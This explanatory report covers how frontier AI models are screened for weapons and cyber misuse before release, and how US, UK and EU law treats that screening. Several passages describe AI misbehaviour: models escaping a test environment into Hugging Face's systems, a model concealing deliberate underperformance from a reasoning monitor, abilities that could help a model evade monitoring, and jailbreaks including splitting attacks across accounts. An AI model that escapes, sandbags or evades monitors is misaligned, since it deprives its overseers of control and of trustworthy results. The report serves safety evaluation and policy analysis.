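# Pre-deployment misuse screening of frontier AI models and its place in AI regulation

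## What is misuse screening, and why did governments take an interest in it?

Misuse screening means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release to find out whether it could materially help someone cause serious harm and whether its safeguards would prevent that. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen their most capable models, and a few governments test some of those models too. Most screening concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. Companies began screening voluntarily. Since 2023 governments have addressed it in executive orders, international declarations and statutes, and much of the current debate is about whether test results are reliable enough to support legal duties.

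### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published after the summit at Bletchley Park, England, similarly defines the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models". This standard shifts whenever a better model appears, so it is awkward to use in a statute. Lawmakers have therefore tended to use the amount of computation in training instead, and a common threshold has been 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

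Deployment means making a model available for use. A developer may keep the model on its own servers and offer access to it, or publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, alter and run them. Models released this second way are called open-weight. Some companies also use the term internal deployment for when their own staff start using a model for practical work. OpenAI requires a safety review both before internal deployment and before release, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

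Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI model to cause. If a patient follows a chatbot's mistaken advice and falls ill, that is an accident. Loss of control occurs when the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI had such a case in July 2026, when models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Bletchley Declaration distinguishes "intentional misuse" from unintended problems of control, and the summit held a separate roundtable on misuse, covering biosecurity and cybersecurity among other risks, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023). In practice, misuse and loss of control overlap. A model that can break into computers for a criminal can also do so unasked, so one test of hacking ability helps assess both risks.

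A capability is something a model can do, whether or not its developer permits it. Safeguards stop users from reaching a dangerous capability: refusal training, classifiers that scan requests and answers, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. A model with strong safeguards may still be highly capable, so screeners have to examine capabilities and safeguards separately.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. The result depends on which tools are used for comparison. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the research organisation METR, quotes OpenAI as measuring help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind as measuring added harm against a world without generative AI. The same model would show less uplift if either company compared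 it with last year's chatbots instead.

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires further measures. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy CBRN weapons. OpenAI has two thresholds. Models that reach "High" need safeguards before deployment, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. Of the twelve company policies METR compared, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover cyberattacks (counting Cohere's concern with malware). Fewer policies cover other dangers, such as large-scale manipulation or AI that speeds up AI research.

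### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. Under the company's published policy, a model crosses the biology threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. The company set that threshold before training began, with help from specialists who worked out how an attack might unfold and at which steps amateurs usually fail. Its testers now find that volunteers do markedly better at a harmless stand-in for one of those steps with Heron than with only the internet. The company concludes that Heron has crossed the threshold.

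That finding does not settle whether Heron will be released. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, explains that some company frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, while others require a second assessment to determine how much risk remains with safeguards in place. Heron's developer carries out this second assessment. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers and monitoring, and then has a team try to get past these safeguards.

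If the safeguards work, the company releases Heron to the public. If they stop casual users but the company doubts that they would stop a determined expert, it may offer the riskier abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. If it doubts that they would stop either group, it withholds Heron and keeps working. Publishing Heron's weights would be a harder decision, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing, and classifiers that run on the developer's servers don't protect downloaded copies. The company would then have to judge Heron almost entirely on its capability.

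OpenAI faced a similar situation in cybersecurity in 2026. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tied the release to stronger safeguards. By November, it was also holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more time to meet the company's safety standards, which cover a model's own conduct as well as its misuse by others.

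The company makes every decision in this sequence, from writing the threshold and running or commissioning the tests to judging the safeguards and choosing the outcome. Governments first became interested in screening largely because companies were making these decisions themselves.

### How a voluntary practice became a subject of law

METR proposed the idea of a published safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order created a category of "dual-use foundation models". Its definition listed three dangers: substantially lowering the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons for non-experts, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human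 control. A model with such abilities counted even if its developer provided it with safeguards in place.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence, to require developers to tell the federal government the results of their red-team tests (structured attempts to find a model's flaws) and what they had done in response. Until officials set a different threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The section that imposed this requirement did not make release depend on the test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

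The Bletchley summit opened two days after Biden signed his executive order. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union joined the declaration, which gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. In his closing remarks, published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), then British prime minister Rishi Sunak went further. He said that only the companies building new models had been testing them for safety, and added, "That must change." The same day, ten countries, the European Union and the main Western developers agreed to work together on tests before and after deployment. China was not part of this smaller group. The agreement, *Safety Testing* (2023), left each government to act within its own law. It also announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security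 Institute (UK AISI), as a public body able to run such tests.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more exact promises. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the AGORA online archive of AI laws and policies, commits each company to assess its models before deployment and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. A company that could not keep the risk below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all. The promises were voluntary, and each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate. Twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

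The companies had until the next summit, in France, to publish their frameworks. METR's December 2025 list includes ten of the original sixteen companies, plus Magic and NVIDIA, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. All twelve published policies describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven cover protecting the model's parameters from theft. The more demanding commitments are less common. Nine policies set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full ability during testing, without which a reassuring result is hard to interpret.

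California's legislature tried to turn commitments of this kind into law. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests and, from 2026, pay for a yearly independent audit. The bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also prohibits release where there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

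Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, though smaller, more specialised models might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. However, he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the successor bill as narrower and as using transparency to keep developers accountable.

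Some terms from the voluntary commitments have since entered official texts. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. Federal policy in the United States has returned to voluntary testing. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

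### The case for and against checks before release

Much of the case for screening models before release is that some releases cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or tighten its safeguards, but it cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have copied. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when developers need to test. Even withdrawing a hosted model does not take back dangerous help that users have already obtained.

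Developers also hold most of the evidence. Before release, only they have the model, including versions that do not refuse harmful requests, and they know how they trained it. A regulator or outside scientist can study only what the company chooses to share. A duty to test and report would give the government some of that information before the public is exposed to the risk. The reporting rule in the 2023 order had this purpose.

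Opponents reply that developers cannot prove safety in advance. During the debate over SB 1047, researchers at the California Institute of Technology called it "virtually impossible" to show that no use of a model would cause catastrophic harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agrees but notes that the bill never demanded such proof. The bill then required "reasonable assurance", which its text distinguished from certainty, and legislators later softened this to "reasonable care". The objection is therefore stronger against requiring a guarantee than against requiring developers to look carefully. It still has some force, because testers find it difficult to bring out everything a model can do, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that quick automated tests often give an incomplete picture. A law that treats a passed test as proof of safety could create the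 false sense of security that Newsom feared.

Screening and the safeguards that follow from it also take time and money. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Little of that overhead comes from testing itself, and OpenAI adopted the monitoring after a failure of control, so the figure is a poor estimate of what a screening law would cost. Delays also hurt the public, because a model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people trying to repair them, who have to wait for its release.

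Some critics would rather rely on liability, which makes a developer pay for harm it carelessly causes. Under liability, the state doesn't have to judge each model, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test. But liability works less well for the harms that misuse screening is meant to prevent, because the damage from a successful biological attack could exceed anything a company could pay, and a court would have to establish what the model contributed to a crime that someone else committed.

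Monitoring after release is the other main alternative. In July 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence about the added risks of open-weight models to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government build up its evidence and its capacity to oversee these models, while keeping the option of restricting them later. That judgement is more than two years old and predates any model that OpenAI rated Critical, but the difficulty of deciding with limited evidence remains. The Assembly committee quotes the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as warning that early measures may prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may make mitigation impossible. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, monitoring can supply some of that evidence while the company can still change or withdraw the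 model. Once the company has published the parameters, it may learn from monitoring what went wrong, but it cannot take the model back.

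## How is a frontier model screened for misuse before release?

Developers and government institutes use five main methods to screen a model. They ask it questions, give it tasks to carry out with software tools, have experts probe it, compare people working with and without it, and attack its safeguards. Attacking the safeguards shows how hard it is for a user to reach a dangerous capability, while the other methods examine the capability itself. Testers usually begin with quick, automated tests and move on to slower studies if the results worry them.

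### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum describes them as covering knowledge related to what an attacker might look for.

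The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, is closer to laboratory work. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each describes an experiment, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats a score of 31% as a warning sign, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. Astra scored 55.78%.

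OpenAI gave Astra three more sets of biology questions, with mixed results. On 108 questions about errors in well-known published procedures, Astra scored 41.36%, below the 54% that marks the 80th percentile of experts. On 156 questions about unpublished procedures that scientists had written up from their own practice, it scored 48.44%, above the expert threshold of 36.4%. Astra therefore did better relative to experts on the unpublished procedures, although a model trained on public text might be expected to do better on the published ones. Different groups of experts, one of 19 people and one of 12, set the two thresholds, so each threshold depends partly on who took the test.

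The Frontier Model Forum estimates that an assessment based mostly on automated benchmarks takes days. Most of the human work comes earlier, when specialists write the questions and other specialists answer them to provide a comparison. A high score shows that the model can supply knowledge that people once needed an expert for, but not that a novice could use the answers at a laboratory bench. A low score is reassuring if the questions cover what an attacker would need to know and the model answered as well as it could. Once the best models score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four question sets for this reason.

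### Agentic tasks and simulated networks

Agentic tasks test whether a model can carry out an attack, not just explain one. Testers connect the model to software tools and let it take a series of actions towards a goal. Many cybersecurity tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. UK AISI rates its exercises by how long an expert would need, up to 12 hours for the longest. It timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest.

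Each exercise tests a narrow set of skills. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, argues that tests of isolated tasks understate the risk of a real operation. However, its *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks but fail to combine them, which would mean that such tests overstate what a model can do in a full attack. Testers need longer tasks to find out whether their tests understate or overstate the risk.

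UK AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network it built, called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. To get there, it must explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and testers score partial progress, so a model that stalls halfway still produces a useful result. The model works with standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

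In April 2026, UK AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

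The results changed within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but enough to show that a model can complete a task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the later confusion about the two models to people comparing GPT-5.5 with the older checkpoint, and to benchmark scores so close to the maximum that they hid the difference. A screening result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a developer that keeps training the model may release a more capable version. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are looking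 for automated ways to confirm that a model has not changed much since its test, but that these are not yet reliable.

A completed attack shows that the model can break into a small, weakly defended network without help. UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders and suggests that capture-the-flag exercises are approaching saturation. An incomplete attack is harder to interpret. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so it might have succeeded more often with a larger budget.

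### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists imitate an attacker or try to misuse the model. An expert can follow up an interesting answer, change approach when something fails, and notice when a plausible answer would not work. In one of SecureBio's tests, a version of Astra produced the first answer to receive full marks on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's reviewers then found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability that an automatic score would have missed, and they left open whether it would work in practice.

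OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do by itself, so it had the model spend many hours searching real software for unknown flaws. Security experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results. OpenAI forbade them to suggest directions or share what they knew, because the test would otherwise have measured what a skilled person and a model can do together.

This work takes longer than running a benchmark and requires people who are in short supply. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a close assessment of specific dangerous skills, including automated tests, manual tests and expert review, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. A successful break-in is strong evidence because it is hard to dispute, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence, since another team, or the same team with another week, might have found a way.

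### Human uplift trials

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. Researchers give two groups of volunteers the same task. One group can use the model, while the other works with ordinary resources such as the internet. In biology, the volunteers are often novices and the task is a harmless stand-in for part of a dangerous process. The difference between the groups' success rates is a direct estimate of uplift.

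The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers can run one for every model. It suggests running them occasionally to learn about AI models in general, and applying the findings to similar models. A study can also help testers interpret tests that take fewer resources, by showing what benchmark score corresponds to real help for novices.

If the group with the model does much better, the model has removed a real obstacle for them. But the organisers also remove obstacles by providing a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which an attacker would have to find alone. If the groups do equally well, the model may be of little use, or the trial may have been too small to detect the difference. A slightly different task might also have produced a different result.

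OpenAI considered earlier laboratory trials when it assessed Astra's biological capability, but the new evidence came mainly from the four sets of questions. Astra passed the warning mark on three of them after adjustment for refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having reached its High threshold, and added that further trials might change this conclusion.

### Tests of safeguards

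Once testers know what a model can do, they have to find out whether users can get it to do those things. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The simplest test uses a fixed collection of jailbreaks and counts how many the model resists. OpenAI takes half of its collection from an attacking model that played no part in Astra's training, to check that Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks.

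A harder test uses attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports these results for a given number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists every one. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt would pass a test of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The choice of prompts may explain part of this gap. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that attackers designed its fixed set of prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models would probably do worse on it.

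Refusal is only one layer of protection, and OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that check requests in the finished product. In biology, the company worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because it believes an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. In cybersecurity, a user can split an attack into requests that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI says it therefore assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations.

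Automated attackers can run the first rounds of safeguard testing with little human effort, but human testers have to keep looking for new jailbreaks, and after release the developer has to respond to those that outsiders find. OpenAI, for example, keeps a response team on duty around the clock. Frequent successful attacks show that the safeguards don't work, while a low success rate shows only that they withstood the attacks testers thought of in the time they had. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so testers also need to check how often the model refuses harmless requests.

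### Elicitation, and why evaluators ask for models that don't refuse

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. It matters most when a model does badly, because poor prompting, missing tools or a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Developers therefore often keep a version with little or no training to refuse, called "helpful-only" or "low-refusal". The Frontier Model Forum's reason is that even attackers with modest resources can often get round refusals through jailbreaks or some extra training. A score that reflects refusals would therefore be a poor measure of what those attackers could obtain.

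One of Astra's biology tests shows how much the scoring of refusals can affect a result. OpenAI asked 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people normally pick up by working in the field, and set the warning mark at 80%. Astra's plain score was 63.33%, or 38 correct answers. OpenAI then counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, which gives an upper limit on what the model might know, and the score rose to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out in its own tests, a method that would give about 86% here. Both corrected scores are above the warning mark, but a reader who saw only the plain score would have concluded that the model was well below expert level.

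Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test a model without its safeguards. SecureBio received helpful-only versions of Astra, and OpenAI switched off its product's classifiers during the capability tests. UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, UK AISI also turned on live internet access so that the model could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's.

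Models show more ability when testers put more effort into drawing it out, so testers have to decide when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to the resources of a realistic attacker, with a margin for techniques that people discover after release. UK AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its set of shorter cyber tasks. It knows that this understates their ability, but without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to measure progress. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six longest tasks, and it completed the sixth every time once UK AISI removed the limit.

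A model might also underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging, so a low score is less reassuring.

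### From cheap tests to costly ones

The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence of tests that starts with those requiring the fewest resources. Developers first compare the new model with earlier ones on general and specialised benchmarks. If it is clearly weaker than a model they already consider safe, they can stop testing. Otherwise, they look for a bottleneck, a step in a dangerous project at which people without expert knowledge usually fail, and test whether the model can help them get past it. If they can't find any remaining bottleneck, they may simulate a large part of the threat, for example with an uplift trial or an attack on a test network. In practice, developers often run several of these tests in parallel.

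The early stages work as rule-out tests. If designing a new pathogen requires a skill that is harder to apply in a real project than in a simplified test, and a model fails the simplified test, the developer infers that it can't design the pathogen either. OpenAI used this reasoning to conclude that Astra had not reached Critical, its higher threshold in biology, which covers helping experts create new threats. It gave Astra four prediction tasks based on laboratory data, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all of them.

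In one of these tasks, the model had to predict how well different versions of a virus shell would assemble. The score measured how closely its ranking matched the laboratory results, with 1 for a perfect match. A simple baseline scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600 that OpenAI had set on the advice of experts inside and outside the company. The result depended on the choice of threshold, since Astra would have exceeded one of 0.5. For each of the other three tasks, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and acknowledged that it was difficult to choose a number.

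A rule-out test can also fail for more mundane reasons, such as a clue in the test software. In a biology test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one would bind, because the name of a setting in the software included the words "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts.

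As models improve, they fail fewer of the tests that are easy to run, and dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company warned that a clear rule-out of its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". He also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

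A developer that can no longer rule out a danger can pay for a more realistic study, or it can assume that the model is dangerous and add safeguards. OpenAI did the latter when it rated Astra High in biology. Assuming danger is often quicker, and it is cautious as long as the safeguards work. As a result, a model can be rated High or Critical before anyone has shown that it is that dangerous.

### How OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra

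OpenAI used both test results and judgement in its decisions about Astra's hacking ability. Under its rules, the company classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of flaws) at all levels of severity, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

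On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the conclusion rested on a few days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts. The test scores were strong, but OpenAI had to judge whether they were strong enough to make a rule-out impossible. It acted on that judgement before further testing had settled the matter, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extending its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

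OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), was weaker evidence for this than it first appeared, because the flaws were public and its training data may have included descriptions of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

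The tests under expert supervision were closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI had up to 64 copies of Astra, with access to the web, work together to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the version tested lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in a further 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

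These results are impressive, but they cover one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" systems. Outside evidence was more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* confirms that neither model solved any of the seven challenges in its hardest category, Elite. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong, because Irregular used different targets and a tester can always miss a capability. But no single score made Astra Critical; OpenAI's staff looked at a collection of results and decided that the model fitted the description.

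The release decision involved even more judgement. OpenAI had measured how often Astra refused dangerous requests, but its rules require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no test measures that. An internal advisory group made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company's leaders approved Astra's release.

From 3 September, OpenAI offered Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme for security work, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers received the advanced hacking functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the general version as limited to defensive work, such as checking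 code for flaws, and blocked from creating exploits. The measurements showed that the unrestricted model was dangerous, but OpenAI still had to decide which customers to trust and exactly where to draw the line between defensive and offensive work.

UK AISI also examined Astra before its release, including whether people could monitor it by reading its written reasoning. It found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of cases, up from 48%. UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it had too little time to test Astra on longer tasks and made no claim about whether the model would escape notice. OpenAI went ahead and released Astra, relying partly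 on monitoring of its reasoning and actions.

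## What must a developer show under European Union law?

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a highly capable model to look for large-scale dangers, including misuse, and to reduce them. The developer must show the European Commission, the EU's executive, how it assessed the model and what it did about the risks. It doesn't have to prove that the model is safe or get permission to release it. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

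### Which models the law covers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". The legal definition is in *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. A systemic risk must come specifically from a model's most advanced capabilities and be able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Misuse can meet this definition, and a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gives cyber misuse as an example.

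Lawmakers again used computation as a first approximation. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the figure in President Biden's order and California's SB 1047, so the EU's rules cover models trained with less computation. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. It can also designate a model below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

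Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model with a worrying biology result, had planned to train it with 3 × 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron will cross the threshold, which could be before training begins. The developer may argue at the same time that Heron exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must substantiate this claim, and if the Commission rejects it, Heron is still classed as a model with systemic risk. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate Heron as a model with systemic risk when it finds out.

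Publishing Heron's parameters under an open licence would not release the developer from these duties. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, the Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, but not models with systemic risk.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 imposes four duties on developers of models with systemic risk. The first, which is the closest to misuse screening, requires them to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

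The second duty is to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Finally, they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks. This matters for misuse because a thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

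The article doesn't name any test, passing score or level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. Finding that Heron gives novices real help with a biological weapon would not itself put its developer in breach, but failing to test properly or doing too little about the finding would. The article doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, and most of the detail is in a separate, voluntary document.

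### From the framework to a release decision

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, civil society and others. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

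A company that signs the Code starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the policies that companies adopted after the Seoul summit. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises its contents. The company sets out when during a model's development it will run quick evaluations, for example after a certain amount of training. It defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It also explains how advice from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

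The company next identifies the risks. The Code specifies four that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to distort the beliefs of large populations

Misuse screening mainly concerns the weapons and cyber risks, though people can also use a model to manipulate others. The company must also search for systemic risks outside this list, using incident reports and advice from the AI Office, among other sources. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how harm could happen. Heron's developer might describe a group with basic scientific training that uses the model to get past a step where amateurs usually fail.

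The company must then establish how likely and how serious these scenarios are, and a benchmark score alone is not enough to do this. The company gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and research on how attackers work. It also evaluates the model, using methods such as question sets, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies. An appendix sets technical criteria for these evaluations. The company combines the results into a risk estimate, which may be a number, a position on a scale or a description in words.

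The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its estimate with the risk tiers in its framework. These tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that none of the company's models has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model gains abilities after the assessment, testers failed to bring out abilities it already had, or users find a way round the safeguards. On paper, the Code therefore addresses some of the weaknesses of rule-out tests. However, each company proposes its own criteria and margin, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same results.

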